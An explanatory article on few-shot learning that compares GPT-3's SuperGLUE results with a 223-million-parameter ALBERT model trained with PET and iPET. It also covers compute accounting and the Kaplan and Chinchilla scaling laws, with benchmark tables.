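# Small language models, task reformulation and the few-shot performance of much larger models

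## Few-shot learning, model size and the rewording of tasks

Few-shot learning means teaching a model a task with a handful of labelled examples, typically 10 to 100, where earlier methods used thousands. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, could do this on a wide range of language tasks, and they credited its scale. Within months, Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, reported a slightly higher average score than GPT-3's on the SuperGLUE benchmark (74.0 against 71.8) with a model of 223 million parameters, about 1/785 the size. Either size matters less than GPT-3's results suggested, or the two models used their examples differently.

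### Pretraining and two kinds of language model

A parameter is one of the learned numbers inside a model. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model combines these with its parameters through many multiplications and additions to give every token in its vocabulary a score. Pretraining sets the parameters using ordinary text. The training program hides a token, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts each parameter slightly so that the correct token scores higher. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden tokens are the answers.

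An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-3, predicts the next token from the text before it. A masked language model fills gaps and can use the text on both sides. The best-known masked model is Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it by choosing 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random and having the model recover them. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol. They replaced the rest with random tokens or left them unchanged, because the mask symbol would not appear in the model's later tasks.

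The difference in direction probably matters for tasks that compare two sentences. The smaller BERT has 110 million parameters, the same as OpenAI's first GPT model, and nearly the same design apart from direction. On one sentence-pair task, with the same 2,500 training examples, BERT scored 66.4 and GPT 56.0. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) treats BERT's lead over GPT on such tests as evidence for reading in both directions. But BERT was also pretrained to predict whether one sentence followed another, which is similar to a sentence-pair task, so direction may not explain the whole gap.

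### Putting a pretrained model to work

The task used as an example throughout is textual entailment, which means deciding whether sentence A implies sentence B. In a case from *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), A is "Mia likes pie" and B is "Mia hates pie", so the answer is no.

Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled pairs of this kind and changes the model's parameters. According to Brown and colleagues, it typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Afterwards the model no longer needs the examples and takes only the new pair as input. Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. Each of the BERT results took at most an hour of fine-tuning on a single Google chip.

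In-context learning leaves the parameters alone and places the examples in the model's input. Brown and colleagues distinguish three settings by the number of examples:

- **Zero-shot.** The input holds a description of the task and the new pair, for instance "Mia likes pie. question: Mia hates pie. True or False? answer:", and the model has to continue with the right word.
- **One-shot.** A single solved pair comes first, followed by Mia's.
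- **Few-shot.** As many solved pairs come first as the input has room for. GPT-3 could take 2,048 tokens.

On SuperGLUE, Brown and colleagues used 32 examples per task, and for six of the eight tasks they drew a new set of 32 for every test question. GPT-3 received 32 pairs, each ending in "True" or "False", followed by a pair without an answer. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model given such a prompt learns the task from the examples or recognises one it has already seen during pretraining.

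Brown and colleagues use "few-shot" only for in-context learning, whereas Schick and Schütze also apply it to fine-tuning on a few examples and call in-context learning "priming". The broader usage is more convenient because "few-shot" then refers to the number of examples, while "fine-tuning" and "in-context learning" describe how the model uses them. In this sense, GPT-3 and the much smaller model compared with it were both few-shot learners, with 32 labelled examples per task, but only the smaller model's parameters were updated.

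### One task in three wordings

Before a model can do the entailment task, someone has to decide how to format its input and output. Here is Mia's pair in three versions.

| Wording | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered label | The two sentences, with a marker between them | 0 or 1 |
| Cloze question | Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie. | "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" in the gap |
| Instruction | Suppose Mia likes pie. Can we infer that "Mia hates pie"? Yes or no? | "Yes" or "No" as the next word |

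Numbered labels were standard practice when BERT appeared. Devlin and colleagues added a new output layer to the pretrained model, with one row of weights for each label. The larger BERT represents its input as a vector of 1,024 numbers, so two labels require 2,048 new weights, none of them pretrained. The model must learn from the training examples alone that 1 stands for "not implied", which is a small obstacle with 2,500 examples but a serious one with 32.

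Schick and Schütze use restaurant reviews to show why a task description helps when there are few examples. One review praises the best pizza the writer ever had, and another mentions better sushi at half the price. The two reviews have different, unexplained labels. A third review calls the pizza average and not worth the price. If the labels record whether a review mentions prices, the third review clearly gets the same label as the second, but if they record whether the writer liked the food, its label is unclear. The two examples alone are not enough to determine the answer, but adding a short description of the task is.

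Task reformulation supplies that description. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, define it as changing a task to look more like the ones the model solved in its original training. For a masked model, that means a cloze question, a text with a gap. Schick and Schütze reword the task with a pattern-verbalizer pair. The pattern turns the input into a text with a gap, and the verbalizer assigns a word to each possible answer: "yes" for entailment, "no" for contradiction, "maybe" for neither. The model scores these words in the gap, and the word with the highest score determines the answer. The method needs no new weights because the pretrained model can already predict, to some extent, whether "yes" or "no" fits between two sentences, and fine-tuning starts from there. It also uses the mask symbol again, which Devlin and colleagues expected to appear only in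 pretraining.

The instruction version comes from a template in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which has several others for the same task. It has its gap at the end, which Liu and colleagues call a prefix prompt. An autoregressive model can complete only this kind in the ordinary way, because it has no access to text after the gap. A masked model can fill a gap anywhere, which allows more freedom in the wording.

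To turn entailment into a text task, Google tagged the sentence pairs given to its T5 model with "rte sentence1:" and "sentence2:" and had the model produce strings such as "not_entailment". Schick and Schütze judged such patterns too far from natural language to be useful with few examples.

Schick and Schütze point out that GPT-3's "True or False?" prompt is also a reformulation. The 2020 comparison used reworded tasks for both models, so rewording alone cannot explain how the small model kept up. Other possible explanations include the small model's fine-tuning, its use of context on both sides of a word, and the particular wordings chosen for each model.

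### Three meanings of "larger"

One model can be larger than another in parameter count, in the computation it uses to answer, or in the computation used to train it. The three usually rise together, so they are easy to confuse.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual rules for converting one into another. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. For every token that passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. With N parameters, producing an output therefore costs

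inference compute ≈ 2N FLOPs per token.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a change in each parameter would change the error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in its derivation, it has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. That is another 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. Over D training tokens,

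training compute ≈ 6ND FLOPs.

Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Inference therefore takes about 349 billion FLOPs per token, and training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Both rules omit part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. This part grows with the length of the input, and Kaplan and colleagues estimate it per token as 2 × layers × input length × width. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a maximum input of 2,048 tokens, so the omitted term is at most 4.8 billion FLOPs, or 1.4% of the total. It would equal the 2N term only at an input of about 147,000 tokens. Inputs of that length are no longer unusual, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts attention separately for this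 or a similar reason. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6 to estimate training compute.

Two models can be close on one of the three measures and far apart on another. RoBERTa-Large, a masked model in the BERT family, has 355 million parameters, while one version of GPT-3 has 2.7 billion. Brown and colleagues estimate that the two took nearly the same training compute, 4.3 × 10²¹ and 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, because RoBERTa processed 2 trillion tokens in training and the GPT-3 version processed 300 billion.

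Compute per answer varies even within one model. Suppose an entailment pair takes 60 tokens. GPT-3 uses about 2 × 10¹³ FLOPs to process Mia's pair zero-shot. With 32 solved pairs in the prompt, it processes nearly 2,000 tokens and uses about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Unless the system stores its computation on the examples, it has to repeat it for the next question. A fine-tuned model processes its examples only during training.

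The 2N rule also assumes that each token uses each parameter exactly once. T5 needs less compute than the rule predicts because only half of its parameters are active for any given token. ALBERT, the 223-million-parameter model that Schick and Schütze used, needs more because its layers share one set of parameters, which each token passes through again at every layer. The factor of 785 between parameter counts therefore does not carry over to compute.

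### The SuperGLUE benchmark

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) created the *SuperGLUE* benchmark after models had overtaken non-expert humans on its predecessor, GLUE. They put out a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals and kept eight English tasks that most college-educated speakers could solve but existing systems could not. They excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge. The overall score is the unweighted average of the eight task scores, and if a task has two measures, its score is their average.

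The table gives two reference points for each task. The "random guess" column shows the accuracy of picking an option at random. The figures for BoolQ, CB, COPA and RTE come from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), and WiC and WSC likewise have two options. The "fixed answer" column shows what Wang and colleagues got by always giving the most frequent answer or, for ReCoRD, the name that overlaps most with the other options. The F1 score penalises both including wrong answers and leaving out right ones. Exact match gives credit only for a completely correct response.

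| Task | What the model has to do | Random guess | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 50 | 62.3 |
| CB | Decide whether a short text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 33.3 | 48.4 (F1: 21.7) |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event from two options | 50 | 50.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark each candidate answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | none | F1: 61.1; exact match: 0.3 |
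| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a statement about a news article with a name from the article | none | F1: 33.4; exact match: 32.5 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 50 | 50.3 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 50 | 50.0 |
| WSC | Decide whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun | 50 | 65.1 |

Fixed answers alone score an average of 47.1, and Wang and colleagues estimate human performance at 89.8. A score in the low 70s is a little past the middle of this 43-point range. Some individual scores are very misleading without the last column. For example, an F1 of 60 on MultiRC is no sign of skill. For WSC, the reference points apply only to the original yes/no form. GPT-3 and the small model both had to produce the noun themselves, which is harder to get right by chance.

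Mia's pair would fit into RTE, or into CB, which has a third option. ReCoRD's questions are already in cloze form and hardly need rewording. In most of the tasks, the input includes the text that the question is about, so SuperGLUE does little to test the facts a model has stored. None of the eight tasks requires a long piece of writing.

Equal weighting also gives the small tasks a lot of influence. CB has fewer than 60 questions in its development set, which researchers use for checks before the final test, so one question changes CB accuracy by almost two points. WSC has 146 test questions and counts for as much as ReCoRD, which has 10,000. The small model leads GPT-3 on WSC by about 12 questions, which account for roughly one point of its 2.2-point lead on the whole benchmark.

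## How GPT-3's few-shot scores rose with size

GPT-3 is the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained in the same way, and the smaller ones did much worse on SuperGLUE. With 32 examples per task, the model with 350 million parameters averaged 56.2 on the development set, and the one with 175 billion averaged 73.2. A score of 74.0 from a model with 223 million parameters was therefore surprising. The eight models are also the main evidence that few-shot learning needs size, so it matters what else differed between them.

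### Eight models and 300 billion tokens

Researchers already knew that larger models predict text better and that the improvement follows a smooth curve. A model that picks up tasks from its input has to store many skills in its parameters, so Brown and colleagues guessed that this ability would also grow with size.

Brown and colleagues trained models ranging from 125 million parameters in 12 layers to 175 billion in 96. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture: 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest books and Wikipedia. They gave extra weight to the sources they thought better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages. The larger models trained with bigger batches and a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

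The model's parameters stayed fixed during the tests, and the few-shot prompts usually held 10 to 100 examples from the task's training set. More examples usually helped, but not always, so when a task had separate development and test data, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of examples and kept the best.

### SuperGLUE scores by size

The table gives average scores on the SuperGLUE development set. The few-shot column comes from the list in Schick and Schütze, and the other figures come from Brown and colleagues.

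| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot (32 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.1 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
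| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

The few-shot average rises by 23 points, though it stalls at 760 million parameters and dips slightly at 6.7 billion. The dip is probably noise. It comes mostly from RTE and CB, where the 6.7-billion model got 19 fewer of 277 questions and 4 fewer of 56 right than the next smaller model.

Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is two or three times the size of the one before, and the average score rises by about 2.5 points per doubling. The last model is 13.5 times the size of the one before, which is nearly four doublings. Its average is 6.3 points higher, the largest single gain in the upper half of the table, but that is only 1.7 points per doubling.

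The average hides very different curves for the individual tasks. These are few-shot accuracies, with two kinds of task from outside SuperGLUE added on the right:

| Parameters | ReCoRD | COPA | BoolQ | RTE | WiC | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 69.8 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 52.3 | 49.8 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 350 million | 77.2 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 48.4 | 55.0 | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
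| 760 million | 81.3 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 46.9 | 53.0 | 26.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 83.1 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 | 53.0 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 86.6 | 83.0 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 42.3 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 87.9 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 49.5 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 88.9 | 86.0 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 51.1 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 89.0 | 92.0 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 55.3 | 71.2 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

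ReCoRD, whose questions are already in fill-in-the-gap form, has the smoothest curve, which is nearly flat after 13 billion parameters. BoolQ is flat between 2.7 and 13 billion, and the three smallest models score no better than the 62.3 they would get by always giving the most common answer. On RTE, an entailment task, accuracy stays near 50 up to 6.7 billion parameters and then climbs steeply. RTE and CB, the other entailment task, account for just over half of the final 6.3-point rise, although they are only two of the eight tasks.

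Larger models do hardly any better on WiC, the word-sense task. The largest model scored 55.3, but only 51.4 when Brown and colleagues reran the test with other examples, and 49.4 on the test set, where guessing gives 50. They tried several phrasings without success. They suspected that a model that reads only from left to right is bad at comparing two pieces of text. This may be right for entailment, but it is a doubtful explanation for WiC, because Schick and Schütze's model can use context on both sides and scored only 50.7.

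### Trivia questions and arithmetic

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 no supporting text, so it had to answer from what was stored in its parameters. The largest model got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that larger models absorb more knowledge. Examples did not make up for having fewer parameters, as the 13-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with 64 examples, less than the largest model scored with none.

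Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 arithmetic problems of each type and accepted only exact answers. Accuracy on two-digit addition stayed below 12% up to 6.7 billion parameters, then reached about 50% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. Between the 13 and 175 billion parameter models, accuracy rose from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition and from 7% to 29% on two-digit multiplication. There was no model between these sizes, so we can't tell from these results whether the change is sudden or gradual. Some researchers call abilities that seem to appear only above a certain size "emergent".

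A larger model can also memorise more, and memorised answers could look like skill. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit addition problems and found 17 of the 2,000. GPT-3 often got answers wrong by failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer. Brown and colleagues also checked their benchmarks for overlaps with the training text, because a software bug had left some in. When they removed every question with a possible overlap, the scores on the eight SuperGLUE tasks changed by 3% or less and those on TriviaQA hardly changed. Memorised test questions are therefore unlikely to explain why scores rose with size.

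### Do larger models get more out of their examples?

Brown and colleagues' central claim is that few-shot accuracy rises faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy when averaged over 42 benchmarks, though they warn that this average is only a rough guide. They suggest that larger models are better at learning from context, a process they describe as nested within pretraining. Pretraining changes the parameters slowly. Since ordinary text often contains runs of similar items, such as a list of corrected misspellings, pretraining also rewards the ability to continue a pattern. The model can then apply this ability to the solved examples in a prompt.

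The clearest support comes from tasks with an unusual format. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. When Brown and colleagues presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with solved examples, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 22.0% and the largest model's rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. In another test, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Increasing the number of examples from one to a hundred raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 6.6% to 27.3% and the largest model's from 45.4% to 67.2%. Such strings must be rare in pretraining text, so here the models probably did learn something from the prompt.

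On SuperGLUE, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grows from 9.5 points for the smallest model to 15.0 for the largest. Part of this gap has nothing to do with learning from examples. All eight models scored exactly zero on the WiC task without examples. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50, so the models presumably failed to answer in a form that the scoring accepted. A single example raised the largest model's score to about 49, which is no better than guessing. If the zero-shot scores on WiC had been 50, the gap would be much smaller but would still grow with size, from 3.3 points for the smallest model to 8.8 for the largest.

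On some other tasks, examples help the largest model less than the 13-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, they add 6.9 points to the largest model's score and 15.7 to the smaller model's. On two-digit addition, they add 23 points for the largest model and 40 for the smaller one. The largest model does so well on these tasks without examples that it has less room to improve, especially in addition, where it reaches 100% with them. The gain in percentage points is therefore a poor measure of how well a model learns from its prompt, because it also depends on the model's score without examples.

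The one-shot scores raise a further doubt. For the largest model, the first example adds 10.7 points to the SuperGLUE score, and about 6 of those come from WiC rising from zero to about chance level. The other 31 examples together add 4.3 points. A third of that gain comes from CB, which has only 56 questions, while BoolQ rises from 76.7 to 77.5 and ReCoRD drops slightly. The smallest model does worse with 32 examples than with one. The 13-billion-parameter model adds two-digit numbers correctly 73.0% of the time with one example and 55.5% with fifty.

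Extra examples often make little difference outside SuperGLUE too. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely ending of a short text, GPT-3 scores 78.9 with no examples, 78.1 with one and 79.3 with 20. But on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, its score rises from 14.4 with no examples to 25.3 with one and 41.5 with several. Brown and colleagues think that the questions or the style of the answers were unfamiliar to the model. These results suggest that examples often show the model what kind of answer is wanted. One is usually enough for that, and further examples help mainly when the task or format is unfamiliar.

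### Why every model got the same amount of text

The decision to train a very large model on 300 billion tokens followed from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. These are formulas for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token: the less probability it gives to the correct token, the higher the loss. When nothing but the number of parameters N limits the model,

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

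where N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A similar law with an exponent of 0.095 holds for the amount of text D, so doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6% when text is the only limit.

Someone with a fixed compute budget C has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go into the model:

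best N ∝ C^0.73 and best D ∝ C^0.27.

The scaling formulas implied that with ten times the compute, one should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so training a smaller one until it stopped improving seemed wasteful. Brown and colleagues followed this advice and reported training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than the largest model behind the formulas, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but its loss was still close to the prediction.

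This design makes it hard to separate the effect of parameter count from that of training compute. Training compute (C) is about 6ND, so with D fixed it rises in proportion to N. The largest GPT-3 has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 1,400 times as much compute to train. It is impossible to vary N while holding both D and C constant, because any two of them determine the third. But a smaller model can be trained on more text using the same compute, to test whether the larger model still scores higher.

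### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this systematically. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways. In one they trained each size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. The loss first fell with size and then rose again, and the lowest point marked the best size. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

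L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little training. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the GPT-3 series D is always 300 billion, so the third term is the same for all eight models and adding parameters can't reduce it.

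The best size for a given budget follows from the formula. Replace D with C/6N and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

αA / N^α = βB / D^β,

which means that N^α must grow in step with D^β. Since N times D is proportional to C, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted exponents were 0.46 and 0.54. The other two methods, which do not rely on this formula, gave 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.49 and 0.51. All three differ sharply from Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 and 0.27. Parameters and text should grow at about the same rate.

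Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate. Training programs lower it gradually, which works best when the schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and estimated the losses of shorter runs from the middle of longer ones, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. They also worked mostly with small models, many under 100 million parameters, and the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets.

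Under the new result, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found nearly the same ratio on a different collection of text. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. By this rule, its compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on 3.7 to 4.2 trillion tokens, which would take 12 to 14 times GPT-3's training compute.

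"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested the prediction on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The same compute was used to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% with five examples, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla's few-shot average was 65.1%, against 54.4% for Gopher, and it did worse than Gopher on only four tasks.

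Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher is fairer than comparing it with GPT-3, because Chinchilla used about 1.8 times as much training compute as GPT-3. But the Gopher comparison involves only one pair of large models. Chinchilla's extra training text may also have included more of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought this was less of a concern, than on tests of plain text prediction.

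### LLaMA-13B against GPT-3

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) argues for training smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule minimises training compute, but a widely used model may take more compute to run than to train, and a smaller model takes less to run. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

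Their 13-billion-parameter model, also trained on a trillion tokens, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The table compares it with the models discussed so far. Natural Questions consists of factual questions, again without supporting text. In WinoGrande, the model must work out what a word in a sentence refers to. The figures come from three papers with somewhat different prompts and test sets, so a difference of a point or two means little.

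| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Natural Questions (64 examples) | HellaSwag (zero-shot) | WinoGrande (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² | 21.0 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 31.9 | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 35.5 | 80.8 | 74.9 |
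| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 29.9 | 78.9 | 70.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 28.2 | 79.2 | 70.1 |

LLaMA-13B matches or slightly exceeds the largest GPT-3 in all three columns with a thirteenth of the parameters and a quarter of the training compute. Its widest lead is on BoolQ, where it scores 78.1 zero-shot and GPT-3 scores 60.5. That gap is misleading because GPT-3 reaches 77.5 with 32 examples. The Natural Questions result is more relevant to few-shot learning because both models had 64 examples.

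The most informative comparison is between the two 13-billion-parameter models. On Natural Questions, going from GPT-3 13B to the full GPT-3 adds 8.9 points, while going to LLaMA-13B adds 10.9 with no increase in parameters. More text cannot explain all of that gain, because Touvron and colleagues also changed the mixture of sources and several details of the architecture. By the Chinchilla formula, GPT-3 13B already had about the right amount of text for its size, at 23 tokens per parameter, so the formula alone does not explain how LLaMA-13B caught up with GPT-3 on a quarter of the compute.

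The sources of the training text also matter. Gopher is larger than GPT-3 and was trained on the same number of tokens, yet with 64 examples it scores 61.3 on TriviaQA, while GPT-3 scores 71.2. On MMLU, Gopher leads by 16 points. Parameter count alone would not predict either result. DeepMind used far more books, which Touvron and colleagues suggest is one reason Gopher and Chinchilla do well on MMLU.

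### What is left for parameter count to explain

Larger models still do better when trained on the same text. LLaMA's 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions were both trained on a trillion tokens, and they score 26.1 and 31.9 on Natural Questions with 64 examples. They solve 11.0% and 17.8% of school mathematics problems. The GPT-3 series shows the same effect over a much wider range of sizes. But a model does not need anything like 175 billion parameters to match GPT-3's few-shot performance.

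Since then, parameter count has become an even poorer guide to how much training a model has had. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) lists OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount of text and Llama 3 70B at more than 10 times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this as using more compute in training so that inference needs less. This is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues, because 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

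None of this accounts for Schick and Schütze's result, because even the smallest LLaMA model is about 30 times the size of theirs. A shortage of text also can't explain why the small GPT-3 models did so badly. The 350-million-parameter version averaged 56.2 with 32 examples in its prompt, although it had about 840 training tokens per parameter, more than 40 times the Chinchilla ratio and over five times that of LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model.

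## A 223-million-parameter model matches GPT-3 on SuperGLUE

The small model's score came from pattern-exploiting training, or PET, which fine-tunes a masked language model on cloze versions of a task. Schick and Schütze published PET in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, as a way to classify texts with few labelled examples. For the comparison with GPT-3, they extended it to longer answers and applied it to ALBERT. The 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 also had reworded tasks and 32 examples, but it scored 18 points lower than ALBERT with PET on the development set. The two models differed in how they used the examples and in their pretraining, and Schick and Schütze ran experiments on both differences.

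### How PET works

PET starts with a pretrained masked language model, a few labelled examples, a larger number of unlabelled ones and several pattern-verbalizer pairs. Each pattern P must turn an input x into text with exactly one gap, and each verbalizer v must map every possible label y to a single token.

For every token in its vocabulary, the model produces a raw score for how well the token fits the gap. PET uses only the scores of the tokens that stand for labels. If s(y | x) is the score of the token v(y) in the gap of P(x), the probability of label y is

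q(y | x) = exp s(y | x) / Σ exp s(y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all the labels. This is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

Mia's pair becomes "Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie." Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 1.0, "maybe" 0.2 and "no" 2.3 (these scores are invented). Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.22 and 9.97, which add up to 13.91, so the probabilities are about 0.20, 0.09 and 0.72. The predicted answer is "no". PET compares only these three words, even though another word might fit the gap better.

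Fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct label on the labelled examples by reducing the cross-entropy, which for a single example is −ln q(y | x), where y is the correct label. For Mia's pair, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.72, or 0.33, and it would fall to 0 if the model gave "no" a probability of 1. Schick and Schütze trained each model for 250 steps with 16 examples per step, which is 125 passes through its 32 examples.

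Some patterns work much better than others, and 32 examples are too few to find out which. PET therefore uses several patterns and combines them in three steps:

1. Fine-tune three copies of the model for each pattern-verbalizer pair, with different random seeds, because results can vary a lot between runs.
2. Let all the copies score the unlabelled examples. Average their scores, giving more weight to pairs that got more of the labelled examples right before any fine-tuning, and apply the softmax.
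3. Train an ordinary classifier on the examples labelled in this way.

Suppose a second pattern gives Mia's pair scores of 1.5 for "yes", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1.0 for "no", so it would produce the wrong answer on its own. Before fine-tuning, the first pattern got 60% of the labelled examples right and the second 40%, so their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted scores are 1.2, 0.32 and 1.78. PET divides these by 2 to make the probabilities less extreme, then applies the softmax to get 0.34, 0.22 and 0.45. The classifier trains on all three probabilities rather than just the answer "no", so its training target reflects how close the case was.

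The final classifier learns from the outputs of other models, which is called distillation. It is another copy of ALBERT with a new output layer, and it takes the sentence pair without any pattern and returns a numbered label. That format works badly with 32 examples, but this classifier trains on thousands. The count of 223 million parameters covers only this classifier. Once it is trained, the user can delete the models that labelled its data.

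### Several rounds of labelling

In ordinary PET, a model trained on a poor pattern cannot learn from the others. Schick and Schütze's iterative version, iPET, lets it do so by training several generations of models. The first generation is the same as in PET. For each model, a random quarter of the other models then labels some of the unlabelled text, and iPET keeps the examples labelled with the most confidence, preserving the label proportions of the original set. The model trains again on this larger set, which grows fivefold with each generation. Starting from 32 examples, three generations train on 32, 160 and 800 examples. The last generation then labels text for the final classifier, as in PET.

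iPET can spread confident mistakes from one generation of models to the next, but this mostly did not happen in the SuperGLUE experiments. On BoolQ, CB and RTE, accuracy rose substantially from the first generation to the second and slightly further in the third, while the differences between the models' results shrank. MultiRC was the exception. According to *Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET)*, the page that accompanies the code, iPET can also start without any labelled examples.

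PET and iPET are still in use. *Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself* (2025) treats PET as an important early stage of what researchers now call prompt-based fine-tuning, and *BnBERT-iPET* (2026) applies the iterative version to Bengali.

### Answers of more than one token

The original PET could predict only single-token answers, so it could not handle COPA, WSC or ReCoRD, where the answers are names, noun phrases or whole clauses. Schick and Schütze removed this restriction by giving the pattern as many gaps as the answer has tokens.

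Their example is the review "Awful pizza!" followed by "It was ___." The possible answers are "great", which is one token, and "terrible", which they assume ALBERT splits into "terri" and "ble". To score "terrible", the model uses two gaps and compares the probability of "terri" in the first with that of "ble" in the second. It fills in the more probable token, then calculates the probability of the other with that token in place. The score is the first token's probability multiplied by this new probability.

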